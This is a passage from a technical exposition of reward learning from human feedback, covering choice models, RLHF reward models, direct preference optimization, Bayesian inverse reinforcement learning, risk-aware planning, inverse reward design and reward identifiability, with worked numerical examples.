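Jeon and colleagues compare these in their grid world with a rug. When someone prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, the machine can reject reward functions that favour walking on the rug. It learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the path around the rug is more informative, because the person could have gone anywhere. It also counts against reward functions that give the goal a negative value, because the demonstrator passed up paths that end elsewhere.

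Suppose someone corrects a moving robot arm by pushing it ten centimetres to the side. The push itself shows only where the arm should be at that instant, so the grounding function spreads the change smoothly over the neighbouring parts of the path and keeps the two ends fixed. The machine then works out which reward functions would make this bent path better than the paths that other pushes would have produced. All of these paths end at the goal, so a correction, like the comparison above, gives no information about the goal.

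A numerical example shows what a robot can learn from being switched off. A robot is about to carry the tea across the rucked-up rug, and its owner switches it off in the doorway, for a return of 0. Assume β = 1 and three equally likely candidates for the reward of a spill: 0, −20 and −100. The expected return from crossing is then 5.76, 4.48 or −0.64. The probability that the owner presses the switch is σ(0 − 5.76), or 0.3 percent, under the first candidate, 1.1 percent under the second and 65 percent under the third. After one press, Bayes' rule gives the −100 candidate a probability of about 98 percent, and the robot can apply what it has learned about spills in other rooms. However, the calculation assumes that the owner knew the robot was about to cross the rug. If she thought it was heading for the stairs, the press is not evidence about how bad she considers a spill on the rug.

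Different kinds of feedback can be combined by multiplying their likelihoods, each with its own β, as long as they are independent once the reward function is fixed. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. They also point out that a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give is itself informative. Someone who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the arm probably thinks a nudge would not be enough.

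### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Christiano and colleagues used the two-option formula to train neural networks from human judgements, a method that became the basis of RLHF. Three processes run at the same time. A policy acts in a simulated environment and learns by reinforcement learning from the rewards that a second network, the *reward model*, predicts. People watch pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and say which is better. The reward model then adjusts to fit all the answers so far by minimising

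loss = −Σ log σ(Ĝ(preferred clip) − Ĝ(other clip))

where Ĝ is the sum of the predicted rewards over a clip, without discounting, and β is fixed at 1. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the answers. The result is a single best estimate of the reward and not a posterior. If a person calls two clips equally good, the answer counts half each way, and if they cannot compare them, the pair is dropped.

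Christiano and colleagues changed the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Under plain Boltzmann rationality, a mistake becomes almost impossible when the gap is large, but real people sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Without this assumption, a wrong click on a pair with a gap of 10 would add 10 to the loss and have a large effect on the reward model, whereas with it a wrong click adds at most about 3.

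Contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of clips. On eight simulated robot tasks, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 comparisons. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips and land upright, a task without a known reward function. This took 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

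People have to keep giving comparisons while the policy learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, some Pong policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play, so it captured only part of the true reward.

To train a chatbot, developers ask people to choose between two complete responses to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each response a single number. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) call Bradley–Terry the "de-facto standard" for this kind of learning, but object that one choice shows which response a person prefers, not how strongly. The reward model has to estimate that strength from how consistently people choose across similar pairs. They use extra evidence such as response times, since people tend to answer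 faster when their preference is strong. Some people are quicker than others, so the method compares times only within groups, such as one person's answers. In tests with simulated choices and response times, it matched the accuracy of Bradley–Terry with 61 to 83 percent of the data.

### Direct preference optimization

After fitting a reward model r, developers usually train the chatbot's policy π to maximise

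E[r(x, y)] − κ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt and y the response. π_ref is the *reference policy*, the model as it was before this stage of training, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved away from it. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those that people compared. Rafailov and colleagues, like most of the literature, write β where this formula has κ. It is a different quantity from the rationality parameter. A developer chooses κ to control how closely the new policy must stay to the old one, while the rationality parameter describes how reliably people choose. They are easy to confuse partly because they have opposite effects on the trained policy. More consistent evaluators lead to larger fitted gaps in reward, which move the policy further from the reference, whereas a larger κ holds it closer.

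The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/κ) / Z(x)

If the reference policy is equally likely to give two responses whose rewards differ by 1, the best policy favours the better one by 2.7 to 1 when κ = 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 when κ = 0.1. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the formula impractical to use directly. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this by solving for the reward:

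r(x, y) = κ log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + κ log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels. What remains is a formula for human choices that contains the policy but no separate reward:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(κ log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − κ log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)))

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy to maximise the likelihood of people's choices under this formula, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty still enters through the reference policy. Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and the step is larger when the policy's implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly.

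Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on language models with up to 6 billion parameters. On forum summaries, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for standard RLHF. When human judges compared summaries from the two methods, they chose DPO's 58 percent of the time. DPO is much simpler to run, but it makes the same assumptions about people as a reward model does. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes evaluators' choices wrongly, DPO trains that error directly into the policy.

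### Red buses and blue buses

Luce's axiom leads to implausible predictions when some options are nearly the same. *Conditional Logit Models* (University of Chicago, 2023) credits McFadden with an example in which a commuter likes the car and the bus equally and takes each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses red and the other half blue. The softmax formula now gives each of the three equally good options a probability of a third, so the predicted probability of driving falls from a half to a third even though only the paint has changed. A sensible model would leave the car at a half and give each colour of bus a quarter.

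The mistake is to assume that hidden influences are independent. Whatever makes someone avoid the red bus on a given morning would also make them avoid the blue one. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic" in many situations and proposed a model with correlated influences. Another remedy is the nested logit, which puts the buses in their own group. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, derives the probability of taking the car as 1/(1 + 2^ρ), where ρ is 1 if the buses share no hidden influences and approaches 0 as they come to share all of them. As ρ falls, the car's probability rises from a third towards a half.

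Robots that learn from demonstrations face this problem constantly, because a demonstrator could have followed any number of almost identical paths. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested it on people recruited online. One group saw a grid with an obstacle and two equally long paths around it, and 47.5 percent chose the left one. Another group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, similar to the one already there. Boltzmann rationality, applied to the first group's choices, predicts that the left path's share should fall to 23 percent, but it fell only to 41 percent. The paper's own model, which divides the weight of each path by the number of similar paths, predicted no change. The second group's result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the paper's, although with 37 people the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

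A machine that applied the ordinary formula to the second group would infer the wrong preferences. To explain why 41 percent went left when there were three alternatives on the right, it would have to assign the left path a return about 0.7 higher than the others (with β = 1), though the first group showed no such preference. Comparisons of two clips avoid this problem because the person has only two options.

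### Judging the outcome or the decision

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people comparing two clips prefer the one with more reward. This assumption can fail when the clips are short, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash swerves and is only scraped. The scrape reduces the reward and the approach does not, so the model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car about to crash.

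Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They define the *regret* of a clip as

regret = Σ (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ))

which adds up how much worse each action was than the best one available. The probability of preferring clip A is then σ(regret(B) − regret(A)). If nothing in the task is random, a clip's regret equals the value of its first state minus the sum of the reward collected and the value of its last state. The car heading for the wall has high regret because it ends in a terrible position.

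The two models also treat luck differently. Suppose someone compares two clips, one in which the tea crosses the rug safely (a return of 6.4) and one in which it goes round (a return of 5.12). If people judge by return, both the careful and the careless person prefer the crossing 78 percent of the time (with β = 1). Neither clip contains a spill, so the answer doesn't depend on how much they mind one. If they judge by regret, the careful person prefers going round 65 percent of the time and the careless person only 35 percent, so the answer gives evidence about how much they mind a spill.

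To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Players earned 50 for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each step. The researchers taught players the rewards as sums of money, let them practise, and then asked each of them to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 players. Guessing at random would give an average loss of 0.69 per comparison. The return model's loss was 0.62 and the regret model's was 0.57, so the typical probability they assigned to people's actual answers was about 54 percent and 57 percent, respectively. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

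The difference was larger when Knox and colleagues used the preferences to learn a reward function and plan with it. With small sets of comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the return model. With large sets, both models always did, but only because the researchers had collected extra pairs chosen to help the return model. Without those pairs, the return model led to worse driving than random moves.

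The game had no chance events, so these results support accounting for where a clip starts and ends, but they don't show that people overlook luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how they are asked. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is doubtful when the machine is more skilled than they are.

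Christiano and colleagues' experiments show signs of the same habit. In the racing game Enduro, the score rewards overtaking, but people also tended to prefer clips in which the car was only catching up with others. These preferences helped the policy learn, and it beat one of the standard algorithms trained on the real score. But a reward model fitted to these preferences treats catching up as valuable in itself, when people may have valued it only because it would lead to overtaking.

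For chatbots, the choice between the regret and return models matters less when each comparison covers a whole exchange. Knox and colleagues show that the two models make identical predictions when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one question nearly meet these conditions. In the middle of a long conversation, the predictions can differ because an evaluator may prefer the reply that is more likely to help the rest of the conversation go well.

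## Computing and using a posterior over reward functions

The choice model developers use to fit a single best reward model can also give a posterior, which shows how wrong the best estimate could be. With two candidate reward functions, the calculation takes a few lines.

Suppose a developer thinks that a user values either brevity or detail, with equal probability. Answer A is short and answer B is long. A's reward is 2 higher than B's if the user values brevity, and 1 lower if the user values detail. With β = 1, a user who values brevity picks A with probability σ(2) = 0.88, and a user who values detail picks A with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. The user picks A. The equal priors cancel, so

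P(brevity | A) = 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77

The choice multiplied the odds on brevity by 0.88/0.27, or about 3.3. A second choice of the same kind multiplies them by 3.3 again and raises the posterior to 0.91. With β = 0.1, the two likelihoods are 0.55 and 0.48, so one choice moves the posterior only to 0.54. The user would need to make about sixteen such choices in a row to raise it to 0.91.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

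Ramachandran and Amir showed how to do this for demonstrations, where the candidates are all the ways of assigning a number to every state. They apply Boltzmann rationality to the Q-values of the actions:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′))

If the person's policy stays the same over time, their actions are independent once R is fixed, so the likelihood of a whole record is the product of these terms. The record can therefore consist of scattered moments from different runs and can include mistakes. In the tea example, with β = 1, one trip round the rug has likelihood 0.65 for the careful person and 0.35 for the careless one, so the posterior for "careful" is 0.65.

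Ramachandran and Amir fold the likelihood's denominator into a constant that cancels when they compare two reward functions, but it depends on the reward function, so it does not cancel. Going round the rug is worth 5.12 to both kinds of tea carrier, so without the denominator, seeing someone go round would leave the posterior at fifty-fifty. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, called this form of the likelihood an ad hoc choice and probably the weakest point of the approach. They use the full softmax, as later methods do, and also put a prior on β, so that the machine infers both how reliable the person is and what they want. Only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour, so the priors have to separate the two.

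The prior on rewards can express what a designer knows about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone who knows only the range of the rewards. If most states probably don't matter, a Gaussian or Laplace prior fits better because it peaks at zero. For a task with a few goals, they suggest a prior with most of its weight at the two ends of the range. In a dungeon game, where neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards, they used a prior that links neighbours. They also prove that, for an optimal and fully known policy, Ng and Russell's linear programme finds the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. The programme's penalty on the sum of absolute rewards comes from the logarithm of that prior.

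Nobody can list every reward function, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior with a random walk, a technique called *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. Their version, PolicyWalk, moves over a fine grid of reward functions:

1. Start at a random grid point R and solve the task to find the best policy for it.
2. Pick a neighbouring point R̃ at random, for example the same reward function with one state's reward slightly higher.
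3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under R̃. If another action now beats the one the policy takes, update the policy with a few rounds of planning.
4. If R̃ has the higher posterior probability, move there. Otherwise move there with probability P(R̃ | D) / P(R | D), and stay at R if the move fails.
5. Return to step 2.

The unknown P(D) appears in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio, so it cancels. In the long run, the walk spends time at each point in proportion to its posterior probability. If "brevity" and "detail" were the only points, the walk would move from brevity to detail with probability 0.23/0.77, or about 0.30, and would always move from detail back to brevity. It would therefore spend about 1/1.30 of its time, or 77 percent, at brevity.

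Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random tasks with up to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated demonstrators. It recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. They also proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows only as the square of the number of states. But the proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink as states are added. They considered this harmless because the rewards can be scaled up again afterwards, but with β fixed, smaller rewards make the modelled person's choices noisier. Under the theorem's condition, no reward function can be more than a fixed number of times as probable as another, so the guarantee applies only when the evidence is weak. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's trials of the method, the result depended mostly on where the walk started.

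### The average reward or the most probable one

A machine with a posterior still has to choose one policy. Ramachandran and Amir's answer is to average the sampled reward functions and plan for the average, R̄. The proof uses the matrix of expected discounted visits from Ng and Russell's condition. For a policy π, call that matrix M. The value of the policy in every state is then V = MR, and M depends on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward. So

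E[V(R)] = E[MR] = M E[R] = V(R̄)

A policy's expected value under the posterior equals its value under the average reward function, R̄. The best policy for R̄ therefore has the highest expected value. For the tea carrier with a 0.65 chance of being careful, the average reward for a spill is about −13. Crossing is then worth about 4.9 and going round 5.12, so the machine should go round.

The proof assumes that the machine learns nothing more about the reward before it finishes, which is false if it can watch or question the person along the way. The average also gives more weight to reward functions with larger values. A candidate with 3 percent probability and rewards in the hundreds can affect the average more than one with 97 percent probability and rewards below ten.

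Choi and Kim objected in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that the posterior average includes infinitely many reward functions that conflict with the demonstrations. Their example is a chain of five states, with rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the left end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to head right from every state. Choi and Kim give the machine one demonstration of heading right from each state, along with the three middle rewards, and centre its prior on the true values of the other two. Yet the best policy for the posterior average chooses the jump at the left end, so it stays there and keeps collecting the small reward. With a uniform prior, it wrongly jumps in two states.

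Their alternative is the single most probable reward function, the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate, which gives the right policy in this example. The machine can find it by following the gradient, without a random walk. In gridworld tests with the same likelihood and priors for both methods, the MAP estimate led to smaller losses than the average in seven of eight comparisons. Choi and Kim also show that several earlier algorithms, including maximum-entropy IRL, amount to MAP estimation with different likelihoods.

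The chain example is consistent with the theorem because the theorem is about average performance over everything the person might want, while Choi and Kim ask whether the machine's policy matches the demonstrator's. The policy that performs best on average can differ from the demonstrator's because the choice model allows for mistakes, so five correct actions leave a good deal of probability on reward functions under which some of them were wrong. The reward functions that make all five actions optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and any average of solutions is also a solution. If β were very large, nearly all the probability would fall on these reward functions, and the average would be one of them too. The objection therefore matters most when the demonstrator is more reliable than the model assumes. The MAP estimate has a different weakness because, as Ramachandran and Amir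 point out, the posterior in IRL usually has several peaks, and the highest may be unrepresentative of the rest.

### Avoiding repeated planning

The walk needs thousands of steps, and at each one the machine must compute how a person with the new reward function would behave. This requires solving the task again, or at least updating the previous solution. Researchers have found three ways to avoid most of this work.

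Learning from comparisons requires no planning, because the likelihood depends only on the returns of the two clips, which can be found by adding up rewards. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, used this to apply Bayesian inference to Atari games. They train and then freeze a neural network that turns each screen into a short list of features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so they can total the features of each clip once and store the result. Testing a new set of weights then takes only a few multiplications. Their method, Bayesian REX, draws 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. However, the posterior covers only the final weights, so it leaves out uncertainty about the features, which the network may have got wrong.

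For demonstrations, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the calculation. Getting from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but getting from Q-values to rewards takes one step of the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

For the careful tea carrier, crossing the rug has a Q-value of 4.48 and standing on the rug is worth 5.6, so the reward at the doorway is 4.48 − 0.8 × 5.6 = 0. ValueWalk proposes Q-values, uses them directly in the likelihood, and converts them to rewards in this way only to evaluate the prior. The calculation is smooth enough that the sampler can follow its gradient instead of stepping at random.

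| States in the gridworld | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with gradients | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246 s | 18.4 s | 0.77 s |

The times are for one effective sample, which adds as much information as an independent draw. At 144 states, using gradients speeds up sampling by a factor of about 13, and the change to Q-values speeds it up by a further factor of 24. PolicyWalk and ValueWalk gave matching posteriors on the smallest grid. On continuous control tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft, ValueWalk still took between 2 and 19 hours.

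*Variational inference* is faster because it fits a distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and the machine adjusts the parameters to bring the distribution as close as possible to the posterior. An earlier variational method, AVRIL, took only one to five minutes on the same control tasks. But its posterior is much too narrow, because it keeps a single estimate of the Q-values and ties the rewards to that estimate.

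Bajgar and colleagues corrected this in 2026 with QVIRL, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the Q-values, including the correlations between them. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every action's Q-value leaves the person's choices unchanged, so the data determine the differences between Q-values more precisely than their levels. They compared QVIRL with ValueWalk and AVRIL on 100 random gridworlds, with five short demonstrations in each. QVIRL's 90 percent intervals, which should contain the true reward nine times in ten, did so in 90 percent of states, compared with 89 percent for ValueWalk's and only 52 percent for AVRIL's. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy 100, planning for the average reward scored 75 with ValueWalk, 71 with QVIRL and −22 with AVRIL.

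QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw screen images. On the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, it performed nearly as well as IQ-Learn, a strong method that doesn't compute a reward posterior. The gridworld demonstrators were all simulated using the Boltzmann formula, so the accurate intervals show that the approximation works but not that it would be as accurate for people.

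### Planning for bad cases

The average reward is a poor guide when a small chance of a very bad outcome matters more than a slightly better result on most days. Suppose a robot has the following posterior over how the tea carrier feels about spills. The loss is the value the person gives up when the robot takes the wrong route for them.

| Reward for a spill | Posterior probability | Loss from crossing | Loss from going round |
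|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0 | 0.64 |
| −20 | 27% | 0.64 | 0 |
| −100 | 3% | 5.76 | 0 |

Crossing has the lower average loss, 0.35 against 0.45, so a robot that plans for the average reward crosses the rug, with a 3 percent chance of a serious mistake.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use posterior samples to bound such losses. For each sampled reward function, they compute how much worse the robot's policy is than the best one. They then sort the losses and find a high percentile, which financiers call the *value at risk*. To allow for sampling error, they use a slightly larger loss as the bound. With 1,000 samples, the 950th smallest loss estimates the 95th percentile, but the bound that holds with 95 percent confidence is the 961st. Like Ng and Russell, they restrict the scale of the rewards. They give the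 example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If the bound is too high, the robot asks for more demonstrations before touching a patient.

Abbeel and Ng's feature counts can also give a bound, but it has to hold for every allowed reward function, even one that the demonstrations make extremely improbable. Brown and Niekum's bound is tighter because it leaves out the improbable ones, but it can also leave out a serious mistake. In the table, that mistake has a probability of only 3 percent, so the 95th percentile of the loss is 0.64 for both routes. The 98th percentile is 5.76 for crossing and still 0.64 for going round.

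A related measure, *conditional value at risk*, avoids this by averaging over the whole bad tail. Over the worst tenth of cases, crossing loses 2.18 on average and going round loses 0.64. When QVIRL planned for the worst tenth of returns instead of the average, its score under the true reward fell from 71 to 67, while its score in the worst tenth rose only from 49.0 to 49.7. ValueWalk gained about two points in the worst tenth and lost nothing under the true reward. Planning for the worst cases depends on the tails of the posterior, which a Gaussian approximation describes less well than the centre.

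### A written reward as evidence

Designers often write a reward function themselves, and a machine can treat it as evidence about what they want rather than as a complete definition of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) call this *inverse reward design* in a paper of the same name. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a pot of gold, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. She writes a reward function with weights for gold, dirt and grass, and it works well in the places she has in mind. She doesn't think to give lava a weight because none of those places contains any. The robot later encounters lava on the shortest route. If the robot takes her reward function literally, it gives lava a weight of zero and drives through it.

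Inverse reward design adds a choice model for the designer. Let w be the true weights and w̃ the weights she wrote. The model assumes that she tends to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the environment she was thinking of:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × true return, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces there)

If the true weight on grass were strongly positive, her reward function would have led to bad behaviour in that environment, so the machine can rule such weights out. But no behaviour there touched lava, so she was equally likely to write this reward function whether the true weight on lava is −10, 0 or 10, and the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. The zero she wrote for lava gives the machine no information about the true weight, and neither would more reward functions written for the same lava-free places.

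The robot must then plan cautiously under this uncertainty. Suppose the three lava weights are equally probable and the route through one cell of lava saves steps worth 0.2. The average weight on lava is zero, so a robot that plans for the average reward drives through the lava to save the steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot judge each route by its worst result over a set of sampled reward functions. In the worst case, the lava route is 9.8 worse than the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

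In their experiments, this kept the robot away from lava even when it had to recognise the terrain from noisy sensor readings. The same caution would keep a robot off a harmless new carpet, because the posterior for anything the designer never considered is equally wide. The method also takes a lot of computation, because turning the formula into a probability requires going through every reward function the designer might have written and the behaviour each would have produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate this with a sample.

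### Choosing what to ask

A machine that has a posterior can work out which question would narrow it most. The standard measure is *expected information gain*, which Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, write as

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | R)]

H is entropy, measured in bits. The left-hand term is the machine's uncertainty about how the person will answer. The right-hand term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the reward function R were known, because people answer noisily. The difference is how much information the answer is expected to give about R.

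In the earlier example of a user who values either brevity or detail, the machine initially assigns probability 0.57 to the user picking A, so its uncertainty about the choice is 0.98 bits. Knowing what the user values would still leave 0.68 bits on average, so the question yields an average of 0.30 bits about the user's values. A pair of answers that differ by 3 in one direction under brevity and by 3 in the other under detail would yield 0.72 bits. A pair that is tied under both would yield nothing, even though the machine cannot predict the choice any better than chance. A machine that asked about the pairs whose outcomes are hardest to predict would therefore waste questions on ties.

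To compute the gain, the machine needs new samples from its posterior after every answer. With a neural network, this usually means training several networks from different starting points. Zhou and Biyik avoid the retraining by letting the parameters vary only in a few directions, chosen from an initial round of training. Within those directions they keep a Gaussian posterior and update it after each answer with the extended Kalman filter, a formula long used to track moving objects. On simulated control tasks, their method needed no more comparisons than four other Bayesian methods and ran much faster.

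Information about the reward function is not always useful for acting. In Brown, Cui and Niekum's *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a robot asks for help in the state where the value at risk of its current policy is highest. In one of their gridworlds, every route from the right-hand side crosses a blue cell. A robot that asks only where it is uncertain which action to take keeps asking about states next to blue cells, although the answer can't change where it should go. The risk-aware robot asks once, then asks about a yellow cell that it could avoid. It can stop asking when the largest value at risk falls below a limit set by the designer. In another test, in which people criticised the robot's attempts, a method based on information gain learned more from each question but took 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method.

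### Uncertain reward models for chatbots

Computing a posterior over all the parameters of a large language model is infeasible, so developers use substitutes that need less computation. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four of them. Two train an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that start from different random values, and use the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. The models in one ensemble differ only in a small network on top of a frozen language model, while those in the other also differ in small adjustments throughout the language model. The third method trains a single model with DPO and switches off random parts of it each time it computes a reward. The fourth, a Bayesian linear head, keeps the language model frozen, treats the reward as a weighted sum of the model's internal features, and fits a Gaussian posterior over the weights.

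Models in an ensemble can give an answer different scores even when they agree on every comparison, because comparisons depend only on differences in reward. If one model scores two answers 1 and 0 and another scores them 101 and 100, they agree about which is better and by how much, but their scores for each answer are 100 apart. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps every model's scores centred on zero.

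The comparison measures accuracy by how often a model is right and how often it is confidently right or wrong, meaning that the uncertainty ranges of the two answers do not overlap. It measures calibration by checking, for example, whether answers that a model gives an 80 percent chance of being preferred win about 80 percent of the time. The Bayesian linear head had the best combined score in most settings but lost to the small-network ensemble on one of the three training datasets. The language model's size and prior training mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained to judge answers. *RewardUQ* did not test whether any of these uncertainty estimates lead to better chatbots.

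*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) represents uncertainty about the preference instead of the reward. The model takes some example comparisons along with the pair of answers it has to compare, and outputs a distribution over the probability that people prefer one answer, described by a centre and a concentration. Accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 60.5 to 70.8 percent as the model was given more examples, without retraining. The concentration is harder to interpret because, for a training pair that the model fits perfectly, its best value depends only on the number of examples and a setting chosen by the developer, so part of the model's confidence is built in.

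Once a developer has a reward with some uncertainty attached, it has to go into the objective that trains the chatbot. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that a natural Bayesian way of doing this has an unwelcome effect. Under the usual objective, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/κ), where κ is the strength of the KL penalty. When r is uncertain, one can treat exp(r/κ) as the probability that the answer is "optimal" and average it over the posterior. This is the same as using a single effective reward:

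r̃ = κ log E[exp(r/κ)]

The exponential gives more weight to high values of r than to low ones, so r̃ is never below the average reward. If the posterior is Gaussian with mean m and variance s², then r̃ = m + s²/2κ, and the chatbot gets a bonus for answers whose quality is uncertain. A cautious designer wants to penalize uncertainty instead, because a policy in training tends to find the answers that the reward model overrates. Hahami and colleagues derive the cautious version by imagining an adversary who may shift the posterior towards low rewards but is penalized for every departure from it. The effective reward is then −κ log E[exp(−r/κ)], which for a Gaussian is m − s²/2κ, so uncertainty lowers the reward by as much as it raised it before.

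The difference can be large. Suppose κ = 0.1 and the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two answers. The first is known to have a reward of 1. The second has a mean reward of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the adjustment is 0.09/0.2 = 0.45. With the bonus, the second answer's effective reward is 1.25, and the trained chatbot gives it about 12 times as often as the first. With the penalty, its effective reward is 0.35, and the chatbot gives the first answer about 665 times as often.

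The bonus comes from averaging the exponentials instead of the rewards, which Bayes' rule alone does not require. The usual objective is linear in the reward, so by the same argument as Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, a developer who wants the highest expected score should average the rewards. That average is 0.8, and with it the chatbot would prefer the certain answer by about 7 to 1.

The cautious formula also connects several rules that developers already use with ensembles. It approaches the average score as κ grows and the lowest score as κ shrinks. In between, if the scores are roughly Gaussian, it is the average minus a multiple of the variance. Using this last rule as a shortcut when the scores are not Gaussian can give a result lower than any of the models' scores. For example, if eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and the other two score it 0, then with κ = 0.1 the exact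 formula gives 0.16, but the shortcut gives −0.09. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, where the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score, although with five models the variance itself has a typical error of about 71 percent.

No formula can penalise an error that all the models share. Ensemble members usually learn from the same comparisons, so if the evaluators all missed the same flaw in a type of answer, the models may all assign it similar rewards that are too high, and the penalty will be close to zero.

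## What unlimited data can and cannot reveal about a reward

More data narrows a posterior only where the candidate reward functions predict different data. Two candidates that predict exactly the same choices have the same likelihood, however many choices the machine observes. A reward function is *identifiable* from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would leave only one candidate. This almost never happens, so the useful questions are which candidates remain and whether their differences matter.

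Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn these questions into a test. They treat a data source as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate in the long run, such as the frequency of each action in each state. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if f returns the same data for both. The intended use is another function, g, which might return the optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

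f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For example, a tea carrier who values a spill at −20 and one who values it at −50 both do best to walk around the rucked-up rug. If they always do what is best, watching them cannot reveal which value each one holds, but a robot that will only carry tea past that same rug doesn't need to distinguish them.

The test assumes that the data are unlimited and that people choose exactly as the choice model predicts, so it describes the best case for each kind of data.

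### Potential shaping

Suppose a task has three states in a row, A, B and C, and ends at C. There is no discounting. Moving from A to B earns a reward of 0, and moving from B to C earns 1. Each state also has a number called its *potential*, which is 5 for B and 0 for A and C. We change the reward for each step by adding the potential of the state the person enters and subtracting the potential of the state they leave. The rewards become 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 and 1 + 0 − 5 = −4. The total is still 1 because the 5 added in the first step is subtracted in the second.

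With discounting, and with rewards attached to transitions, the rule is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this change, *potential shaping*, never alters which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. They also proved that any other kind of added bonus can make a bad policy optimal in some environment.

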